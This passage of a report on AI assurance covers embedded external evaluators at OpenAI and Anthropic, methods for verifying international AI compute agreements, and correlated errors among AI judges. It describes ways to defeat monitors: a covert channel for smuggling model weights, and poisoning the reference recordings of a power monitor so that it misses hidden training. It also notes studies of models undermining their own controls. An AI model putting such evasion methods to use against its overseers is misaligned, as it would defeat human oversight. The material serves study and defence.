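To test robustness, the assessor would set the 100 questions aside. They might ask the model to plan a complete project, let it use search tools, or try to get around its safeguards as a malicious user would. If the model gave substantial help, the claim would be false, even if the assessor could reproduce every number in the developer's report. If it didn't, the claim would have more support, but only for the methods the assessor tried.

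The two approaches can also conflict in the opposite way, when a developer's evidence is inadequate but other tests find no danger. Something similar happened in METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about automated research.

The Forum thinks targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, and suggests using both approaches for models closer to it. Auditors rely mainly on their own tests at AAL-1, and also systematically repeat the company's tests at AAL-2. The Forum also describes supplementation, in which outsiders provide expertise or extra staff for a company's own assessment. This can improve the company's work, but it doesn't give readers an independent check of a claim.

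### Pledges to admit evaluators

In September 2026, after a series of incidents involving their models, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access inside a company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted evaluators to have the right to publish their main findings without editorial control by the company.

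On 18 September more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter on the terms such evaluators would need. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five:

- Independence: a frontier AI company should not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. The evaluators should have full editorial control.
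- Range: a company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Transparency: evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
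- Protection: evaluators should be safe from retaliation, including lawsuits, and should keep their funding if their findings are unflattering.
- Access: evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments can see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They should also be able to talk to relevant staff one to one.

The signatories include Brundage and the head of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Evaluators stand to gain from wider access, so they have an interest in these conditions too. In the letter, the signatories caution that embedded evaluation should complement other outside oversight rather than replace it.

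On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator on safety practices. The accord signalled that the government would not regulate the companies for now.

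The accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from the stricter rules on qualifications that she recommends. Her criticism is consistent with the letter from the evaluators, who also have an interest. But anyone can check her criticism by comparing the accord with the rules for financial auditors.

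#### Anthropic's first evaluator

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. That existing business appears to conflict with the letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

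Anthropic has said its embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, including being able to observe training and speak with staff. In October, the company was still working out what Faculty could examine and how it would report.

### The dispute over publication

Concerns about trade secrets arose soon after the promises of editorial independence. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with negotiations between the companies and evaluators. They said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

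Both companies disputed at least part of this picture. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides built a working relationship. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

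The anonymous accounts aren't enough to establish what either company demanded, but Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it wanted approval rights over some reports. A contract that Reuters saw also lets a company block publication of confidential information. The information a company most wants to protect may be what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

The companies had reason to be cautious, since an evaluator who works inside several of them could carry secrets from one to another. One proposal was to bar embedded staff from working at two companies at once. Because few evaluators are available, this would make qualified people harder to find and could leave each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

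METR and Redwood Research had already tried working under tight restrictions. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had deep access to code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers could not take the devices they used out of the building.

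The reviewers found several vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers had no right to disclose any redactions independently. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The review therefore helped OpenAI improve its monitoring but gave outsiders little evidence for judging the result.

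### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a spokesperson said they had violated company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. He feared this would let OpenAI cut corners on safety without anyone outside noticing.

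OpenAI disputed his account. It said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors, was finalising contracts with them, and considered working closely with independent safety organisations a core part of its safety work.

The two explanations may overlap, because a message to an evaluator could also break a rule on confidential information. Deciding between the explanations would require the messages, the policies that applied to them, and evidence of how OpenAI treated similar cases, none of which is in the public accounts.

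thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three dismissed employees had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make other staff more reluctant to talk to evaluators. The open letter's proposed protection from company retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who speak to them. Brundage and colleagues include protected channels for whistleblowers among their safeguards against selective disclosure.

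### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the assessments also support its commitments under the White House accord. Most of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers and users intend.

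| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or later models' controls, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run at first; the scope of a further assessment is still open |
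| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a longer assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; some findings will be public |

The four assessments differ in how far they test OpenAI's claims. Transluce's work is mostly confirmation, since it reviews tests OpenAI has already designed, though it may also use some of its own. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a direct investigation of whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Goodfire's work is closer to supplementation. thezvi compares it to contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire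 for more than $5 billion.

#### Access and publication

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read selected tests, safety case documents and many transcripts. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

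Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. The agreement also forbids publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it.

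The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit. If Transluce found that another internal model was prone to attacks like the one on Hugging Face, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not.

Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may talk only to staff OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. It can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement, so readers would at least know about the gap.

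#### How far the pilots meet the promise

Critics argued that these terms gave assessors much less access than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

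Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The article's main factual points about Apollo and Transluce match what those two organisations have published. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

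Under Brundage and colleagues' standards, the pilots combine features of two levels. Apollo's pilot resembles AAL-2 because Apollo had four months, access to training data and conversations with staff. But an AAL-2 auditor would also examine security, decision records and whether staff follow the company's policies. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Readers could therefore conclude little about OpenAI as a whole, even if all four reports were favourable.

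When OpenAI announced the agreements, Transluce had not yet started its on-site work. The pilots were still at an early stage at the start of December, and the completed review of the monitoring system covered only one of OpenAI's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues had thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year.

### Objections to company audits

#### Payment and dependence

A company that pays its auditor can choose another one next time. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the findings, but that this is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for future work or continued access. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when more than 10 or 15% of its annual fees come from one client. There are so few frontier AI companies that auditors who specialise in them might struggle to stay under such a limit.

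They recommend moving to a system in which companies don't pay their auditors directly, and want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Anthropic has decided to pay Accenture, which follows the older model. Transluce refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure, but OpenAI still decides how much Transluce can see and whether it can return for a longer assessment.

Somebody also has to pay evaluators who refuse the companies' money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model. Donations may cover a few pilots, but regular audits of every frontier company would need more dependable funding, such as a levy on all the companies, paid into a common fund. Auditors would then depend on whoever managed the fund, so its rules would matter too.

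#### Weak standards

An auditor can be independent and still use poor tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that evaluation results often reveal little about what a model will do outside the tested settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, added that results become less reliable as the scope widens from one model to a system and then to many agents working together.

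Reuel's point is a problem for anyone assessing a whole company. Brundage and colleagues would rely less on a single test score and more on combined evidence, including logs, records of decisions and interviews. An auditor does not need to predict how a model will behave to establish that a company ignored its own release procedure. Combining many such findings into one judgement of risk is harder, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the field still needs a standard way to do this.

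They also accept that nobody has yet agreed on sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Some common rules exist, such as AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the conditions under which evaluators work. Transluce will use it to report the terms of its pilot. The standard makes it easier to see how independent an evaluator was, but it doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. Desai describes a service that combines an established security examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

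Brundage and colleagues suggest an oversight body modelled on the US body that supervises auditors of listed companies, which Congress created after accounting scandals such as Enron's. A similar body for AI could set standards, certify auditors, inspect their work and withdraw their credentials. Unlike the White House accord, such a system could penalize auditors for poor work.

#### Too few qualified auditors

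The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Many people with the necessary skills have worked for, or own shares in, the companies that develop these models. Excluding all of these people could leave too few auditors, but admitting them without restrictions would create conflicts of interest.

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else to disclose their holdings. If a long waiting period for former employees would exclude too many experts, recent employees could handle narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. Large accounting or consulting firms could also work with small specialist groups, combining experience of auditing organisations with knowledge of AI. However, a large firm may sell other services to the same company, as Accenture's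 partnership with Anthropic shows.

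## Checking AI developers under an agreement between countries

At AAL-4, auditors assume that an AI company will try to cheat. Inspectors enforcing an agreement between rival countries would also have to assume that the company's government, its chip suppliers and its cloud provider are helping it cheat.

Suppose two rivals agree that neither will train a model above a certain size until it passes agreed safety tests. Each wants to know what the other's AI computers are doing, but neither will reveal its model weights, training data or code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could check such a rule. It is a working paper from the American research organisation RAND and has not been peer reviewed. It covers only work that uses thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. Some of the methods could miss smaller violations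 because they fall within the margin of error.

### What inspectors have to establish

Under the proposal, each country confidentially declares which large groups of AI chips it has and how it used them. Inspectors, acting for the rival or for an international body, then verify four claims:

- The country did the declared work as it reported.
- The declared work followed the rules.
- The country's known data centres did no other large-scale work.
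- The country has no hidden data centres or scattered chips that could together do such work.

The last two claims are about completeness. As with Zhao's email log, a declaration that leaves out a training run can look the same as an honest one. A country that wants to cheat will do so on the claim that inspectors check least well, so the weakest check largely determines how well the arrangement works.

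### The six layers

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and looked for ways to evade more than 20 verification methods. They grouped the strongest methods into six layers. Each layer has a method for verifying each of the four claims, and its methods rest on similar assumptions. In principle, inspectors could verify the whole agreement with any one layer.

| Layer | What inspectors learn from | What they must trust | What would defeat it | Readiness in 2025 |
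|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code and data each chip used | The chips' design, manufacture and protection against tampering | A flaw or back door in the chips | Basic versions common, but probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The taps and the computers that analyse their data | Traffic that avoids the taps or disguises its purpose | Taps and method of analysis both need development |
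| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and other physical signs | The sensors and the computers that analyse their data | Hidden work that looks like declared work or fits within the margin of error | Sensors and method of analysis both need development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | That staff can report safely | A small, loyal group of accomplices | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies and slips in what staff tell inspectors | That accomplices can't all lie convincingly | Well-prepared liars | Could start soon |
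| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted communications and hacking | The agency that collects the information | Good counterintelligence | Already in use for other agreements |

In the chip layer, all of a country's large AI clusters would use the kind of attestation that Apple and Meta use. This layer offers the most detailed view, but the declaring country controls the chips, and its own companies may have designed or made them. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production, so the country might have to replace millions of chips. Taps and sensors are separate devices that technicians could fit to existing machines.

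The other three layers rely on large groups being hard to keep quiet. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a government could limit knowledge of a violation to a few carefully watched people, and AI systems that take over engineering work would make this easier.

Baker and colleagues treat another 15 methods only as supplements because each covers too little or is too easy to evade. Satellite images could miss an underwater data centre, for instance. But few companies have built one, so hiring such a company would create more potential whistleblowers.

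### How layers differ from a chain

In an assurance chain, later checks depend on earlier evidence. If OpenAI had given METR and Redwood false transcripts, many of their findings would have been unreliable, however careful their analysis.

If one layer of verification fails, the others are supposed to still detect cheating. A chip with a back door could sign a false record of its work, but it would still draw power, exchange data with other chips and need people to run it. To hide a forbidden training run, a country would have to deceive inspectors about all of these. Chip designers or factory staff would also probably know about the back door, and might reveal it.

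One layer can make up for another's failure only if the two don't fail for the same reason, and Baker and colleagues describe their layers as "largely independent". Taps and sensors both need trustworthy computers to analyse their data, so anyone who secretly controlled those computers could defeat both layers. A small and loyal enough group of accomplices could defeat both whistleblowing and interviews, and would be harder for spies to penetrate.

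The layers also overlap less for hidden data centres. One proposal is to build chips that block forbidden work. But inspectors would first have to find the chip factories and perhaps the older data centres, probably with the help of staff, intelligence agencies and satellite images. Any one layer still can't establish compliance if its method for checking any of the four claims fails.

### Checking a training limit through network traffic

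A limit on training can refer to the total number of operations or to the number per second, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains. Suppose the agreement limits the total. In the network layer, the check would go roughly as follows:

1. The country declares a training run. It submits the code, the data and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to a secured computer that inspectors can't freely read.
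2. Network taps record a random sample of the data entering and leaving the chips, including the small programs, called kernels, that the chips execute.
3. On equipment that both sides trust, inspectors re-run some of the kernels to confirm that they do what the country claims.
4. Software compares the recorded kernels and data with the declared code and looks for anything that the declaration doesn't explain.
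5. The inspectors receive a short verdict rather than the underlying data.

Baker and colleagues call the fourth step an unsolved problem. Recording the traffic is also difficult. Taps between individual chips would capture the most, but manufacturers would have to modify some of their most advanced and closely guarded technology. Taps between servers are easier to build but miss whatever happens inside each server. Either kind could fill a one-terabyte disk within ten seconds, so it could store only a sample. If the traffic is encrypted, the country must also give the trusted equipment the keys.

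#### Recording at the edge of a data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording only the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. A device would compute fingerprints of this traffic and send them to inspectors as commitments. Inspectors could later pick any fingerprint and require the country to send the original data to a separate, secure facility. Computers there would check that the data matched the fingerprint and re-run the declared work to see whether it produced the same output.

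The device also removes places where a cheat could hide a message. It overwrites unused or freely chosen fields in each packet of data and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries less information. These measures are meant to stop the country from secretly sending a finished forbidden model out through the monitored cables. They would not directly stop it from training the model inside the data centre.

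The largest remaining gap comes from the AI model's own answers. Re-running a model doesn't always reproduce its output exactly, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat could use these differences to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. In their worst case, 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens per second, which gives:

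200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, the country could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that gives more exactly repeatable results could shrink the gap, and some developers already use it.

Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated the device in software, at about 39 million bits per second. A typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion bits per second. Other groups have built hardware that cleans traffic at the higher speed, but nobody has tested the complete design. The design also assumes that inspectors can rule out every other way for data to leave the building, including through radio signals and power lines.

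### Equipment that both sides trust

The computers that re-run a country's declared work must not leak its secrets, and the country must not be able to falsify their results. Baker and colleagues propose using a small group of computers, called a trusted cluster, and dividing control of it between the inspectors and the country. The inspectors supply, secure and operate the chips so that they can trust the results. The country controls the surrounding room so that it does not have to trust the inspectors to protect its secrets. It can block radio signals, supervise the operators, search them when they leave and limit how much information goes out.

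Dividing control is harder for taps and sensors because they have to sit in the declaring country's data centres. The country will worry that the devices contain equipment for spying or sabotage, and the inspectors will worry that the country has altered them. To reassure the country, both sides could agree on one simple public design. The country could scan the devices, keep them disconnected from the internet and take a random sample apart. The inspectors could seal each device in an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, and regularly examine some of the seals.

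A stronger kind of enclosure could surround a whole AI server and prevent it from running work that breaks the rules. This would enforce the agreement as well as verify compliance, but whoever controlled the enclosures might also be able to shut down a rival's computers for other reasons. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues outline a similar scheme. It combines single-purpose verification hardware inside each country's data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified, which can analyse information without revealing it. They also consider placing the separate data centre on neutral ground.

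Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid any processor that both sides must trust. They cite a survey of chip manufacturing which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against sabotage by a highly capable adversary. In their design, each side relies on its own components and monitors the other's. A passive splitter divides the light in the optical fibre, so the declaring country receives a copy of everything sent to the inspectors and can confirm that it contains only fingerprints.

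The device also needs random numbers that neither side can manipulate. Each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. As long as one side chose its number at random, the other can't control the result.

### Checking the same limit through power use

The sensor layer uses different evidence to check the same training limit. Inspectors first test whether the declared run is genuine by choosing random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeating the training between them on a trusted cluster. If the declaration is accurate, they should get nearly the same model as the country did.

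A successful repetition doesn't prove that the country trained the model this way. For example, its "training" code might copy in finished weights hidden in the data. Inspectors could make such tricks harder by requiring the country to start from random weights and use the data in a random order. They could also look for signs in each checkpoint that the model had memorised the data it saw most recently. These defences have had only limited experimental testing, and a new kind of forgery might get past them.

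The inspectors then need to know whether the chips did anything else. Electricity meters can show how many hours each chip was active. To estimate how many of those hours the declared run explains, inspectors can use this formula:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the work achieves. In an invented case, the agreement allows 3 × 10²⁵ operations for one model, and a country declares a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵. Its 10,000 chips were active for 90 days. Each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and inspectors assume a utilisation of 50%.

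- Active time: 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours
- Time explained: 2.7 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) = 15 million chip-hours
- Time unexplained: 6.6 million chip-hours

In the unexplained time, the chips could have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁵ more operations. If the country used them on the same model, it broke the limit. But if its software was less efficient and reached only 35% utilisation, the declared run would have taken up nearly all the active time. The meter readings would be the same in both cases.

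Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Inspectors could narrow the range by modelling the declared work in detail or by helping the country run it more efficiently. They could also track each chip's power use from moment to moment, because training and answering users' questions produce different patterns.

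### Tests of power sensors in 2026

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether an outside sensor can detect these patterns. They clamped a probe around the power supply of one NVIDIA H200, a high-end AI chip, and recorded 930 five-second traces of its current. The chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. A program trained on the traces identified whether the chip was training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI. It was 97% accurate on models left out of its training data.

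Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways, each of which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested the program on each disguise after it had learned from the other three but not that one. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth, which hid small training updates among long stretches of ordinary model use. Adding a rule that checked for a brief dip in power at each update raised this to at least 98%.

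The sensor layer has to do more than distinguish training from other work. A country may be allowed to train some models, so inspectors also need to know whether a chip is doing the particular work the country declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that comes closer to checking this. Kimpson recorded the supply current of an H200 while it did only declared work, which consisted of running a small language model and sitting idle. The monitoring program learned the patterns in these recordings and raised an alarm when the current differed from them, so it needed no examples of cheating.

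With a full set of recordings, the monitor detected all 188 episodes in which Kimpson alternated training with declared work, after a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for most of that time and did less than half an hour of declared work for users. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be harmless. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation before anyone concludes that a country cheated.

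#### Corrupting the reference recordings

Kimpson also tested the monitor with incorrect original recordings. When the recordings left out all idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so inspectors would notice the mistake at once.

Other errors gave no warning. The monitor uses some of the recordings to learn what declared work looks like and others to set how unusual a signal must be to trigger an alarm. When idle time appeared only in the second group, this threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

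A country could cause the same failure deliberately by secretly training a model while the inspectors make their recordings. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level. The monitor then missed every sample of one well-hidden training run. It still caught more than 99% of undisguised training, so inspectors who tested it with an ordinary training run would have thought it worked.

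Baker and colleagues' layers may be able to replace one another, but the monitor's result in this layer depends entirely on earlier recordings. Someone must therefore witness those recordings and make sure that the chip does only declared work while they are made.

Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, far fewer than a leading model. Neither study involved an opponent who kept adjusting a disguise until the monitor missed it. The results make the sensor layer more plausible but don't show that it would work in a data centre with thousands of chips and many kinds of declared work.

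*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), which Kimpson co-wrote, derives an upper limit on how much hidden computation is consistent with a given record of power use. According to Kimpson, this limit becomes much tighter once inspectors can re-run the declared work, which supports Baker and colleagues' proposal to combine sensors with re-running.

### How soon countries could rely on these methods

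Harack and colleagues think that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They consider verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons very limited now and expect it to remain so. Baker and colleagues give no date, but expect that countries will be able to get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until researchers solve a list of open problems.

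Baker and colleagues concentrate on large groups of chips, while Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites too. If that assumption is correct, a country would have many more places to hide a training run. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that training on thousands of consumer devices would undermine their technical layers, though it would probably involve more people who could reveal it.

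The two studies also disagree about intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as a full layer, although they call its effectiveness unclear. Harack and colleagues consider it of limited use because one country can't reliably learn the details of another's computing without the other's cooperation. A spy might well reveal a hidden data centre, but would have more trouble finding out how many operations a known one had used on a particular model. Miles Brundage, who also led the work on AI Assurance Levels, contributed to both studies, so they are not fully independent.

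By April 2026, the tools were still far from ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rated 20 hardware methods by feasibility and found that those most needed for verifying treaties, including meters built into chips and ways to prove how a model was trained, were still in research and development.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require operators to declare their work and let inspectors have it re-run. If the available methods could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is off much more easily than they can identify what a running chip is computing, but the country would lose all legitimate use of the chips while they were off.

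## How much a second or third check adds

Baker and colleagues propose six layers because one layer may catch what another misses. People add checkers to an audit for the same reason, but the number of checkers is a poor measure of assurance because checkers that tend to miss the same faults provide little more than one of them alone. Rowstron's experiment may have had this weakness, since the tool he used to check his AI examiner appears to have run on the same Gemini model as the examiner.

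### The chance that two checkers both miss a fault

Suppose that checker A misses a fault with probability pA and checker B with probability pB. The probability that both miss it is:

pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)pB(1−pB))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they miss faults independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same faults. The first term is the probability for independent checkers, and the second is what the correlation adds.

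If each checker misses 10% of faults, the square root comes to 0.09:

- ρ = 0: 0.01 + 0 = 1%
- ρ = 0.4375: 0.01 + 0.4375 × 0.09 = 4.9%
- ρ = 1: 0.01 + 0.09 = 10%

Out of 1,000 faults, one checker would miss 100. Adding an independent second checker would reduce that to 10, but adding one whose misses have a correlation of 0.4375 with the first checker's would leave 49. The correlated check still halves the number of missed faults, but anyone who multiplied the two miss rates would expect only about a fifth as many missed faults as there actually are.

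For a larger panel, a formula from survey sampling gives the effective number of checkers:

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

A panel's effective number of checkers is the number of independent checkers whose average would vary by chance as much as the panel's does. If n checkers each miss a fault with probability p, the variance of their average is p(1−p)/n when they are independent. A correlation of ρ between each pair multiplies this variance by 1 + (n−1)ρ, so the effective number is n / (1 + (n−1)ρ). Nine checkers with a correlation of 0.4375 have an effective number of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.4375) = 2. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is about 2.3 in this case.

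### Nine AI judges worth about two

At a correlation of 0.4375, nine checkers are worth exactly two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated this value from the headline result of Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which measured how often AI models make the same mistakes when they judge text in place of people. Kohli used nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of the datasets, it decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, it chose between two hypotheses. Each item had labels from a hundred people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the most common label.

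On the main dataset, the nine judges were wrong on 28 to 36% of the items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. On the other two datasets, it was worth 2.35 and 2.48. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items in the main dataset, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When the judges all agreed on an answer, it was still wrong 9.1% of the time.

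A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On the other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but identifying the best judge requires knowing the correct answers.

Using models from different companies barely helped. Two models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than two from different families, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair, at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent judges. Telling the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

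Where people disagreed about an item, more than one label may have been reasonable, so some of the shared errors may be defensible. However, on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Human labels are also correlated. Kohli estimated that ten of them were equivalent to between four and six independent ones. He drew those labels at random for each item, so their correlation comes from some items being harder than others.

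#### Newer and larger panels

More recent models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs from one benchmark. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.41 models with independent errors. This estimate is uncertain because the models made few errors, and the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.42 and 0.68. Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies as among three of Google's Gemini models.

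Hossain and colleagues then added five weaker models with public weights to six leading ones, which raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. Yet the mixed panel of eleven was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. A coin toss is also independent of every other judge, so independence helps only if the checker is also reasonably accurate. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict a panel's accuracy, or mean that a panel of that size could replace the full one.

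A panel can also have a low effective number of independent judges and still beat each of its members. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling product data, found that 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent judges, but that the panel outperformed every one of them. Adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt, because the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the benefit of adding judges from a pool of thirteen levelled off at about three. *RoPoLL* measured the correlation of the judges' scores, which includes agreement on correct answers.

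These panels vote or average their scores, but in an audit a single checker who finds a fault can report it even if eight others saw nothing. So the panels' accuracy figures don't apply directly to audits. The correlations are more relevant, but nobody has shown that they would be similar for models checking an agent's records.

### Grading an audit's independence

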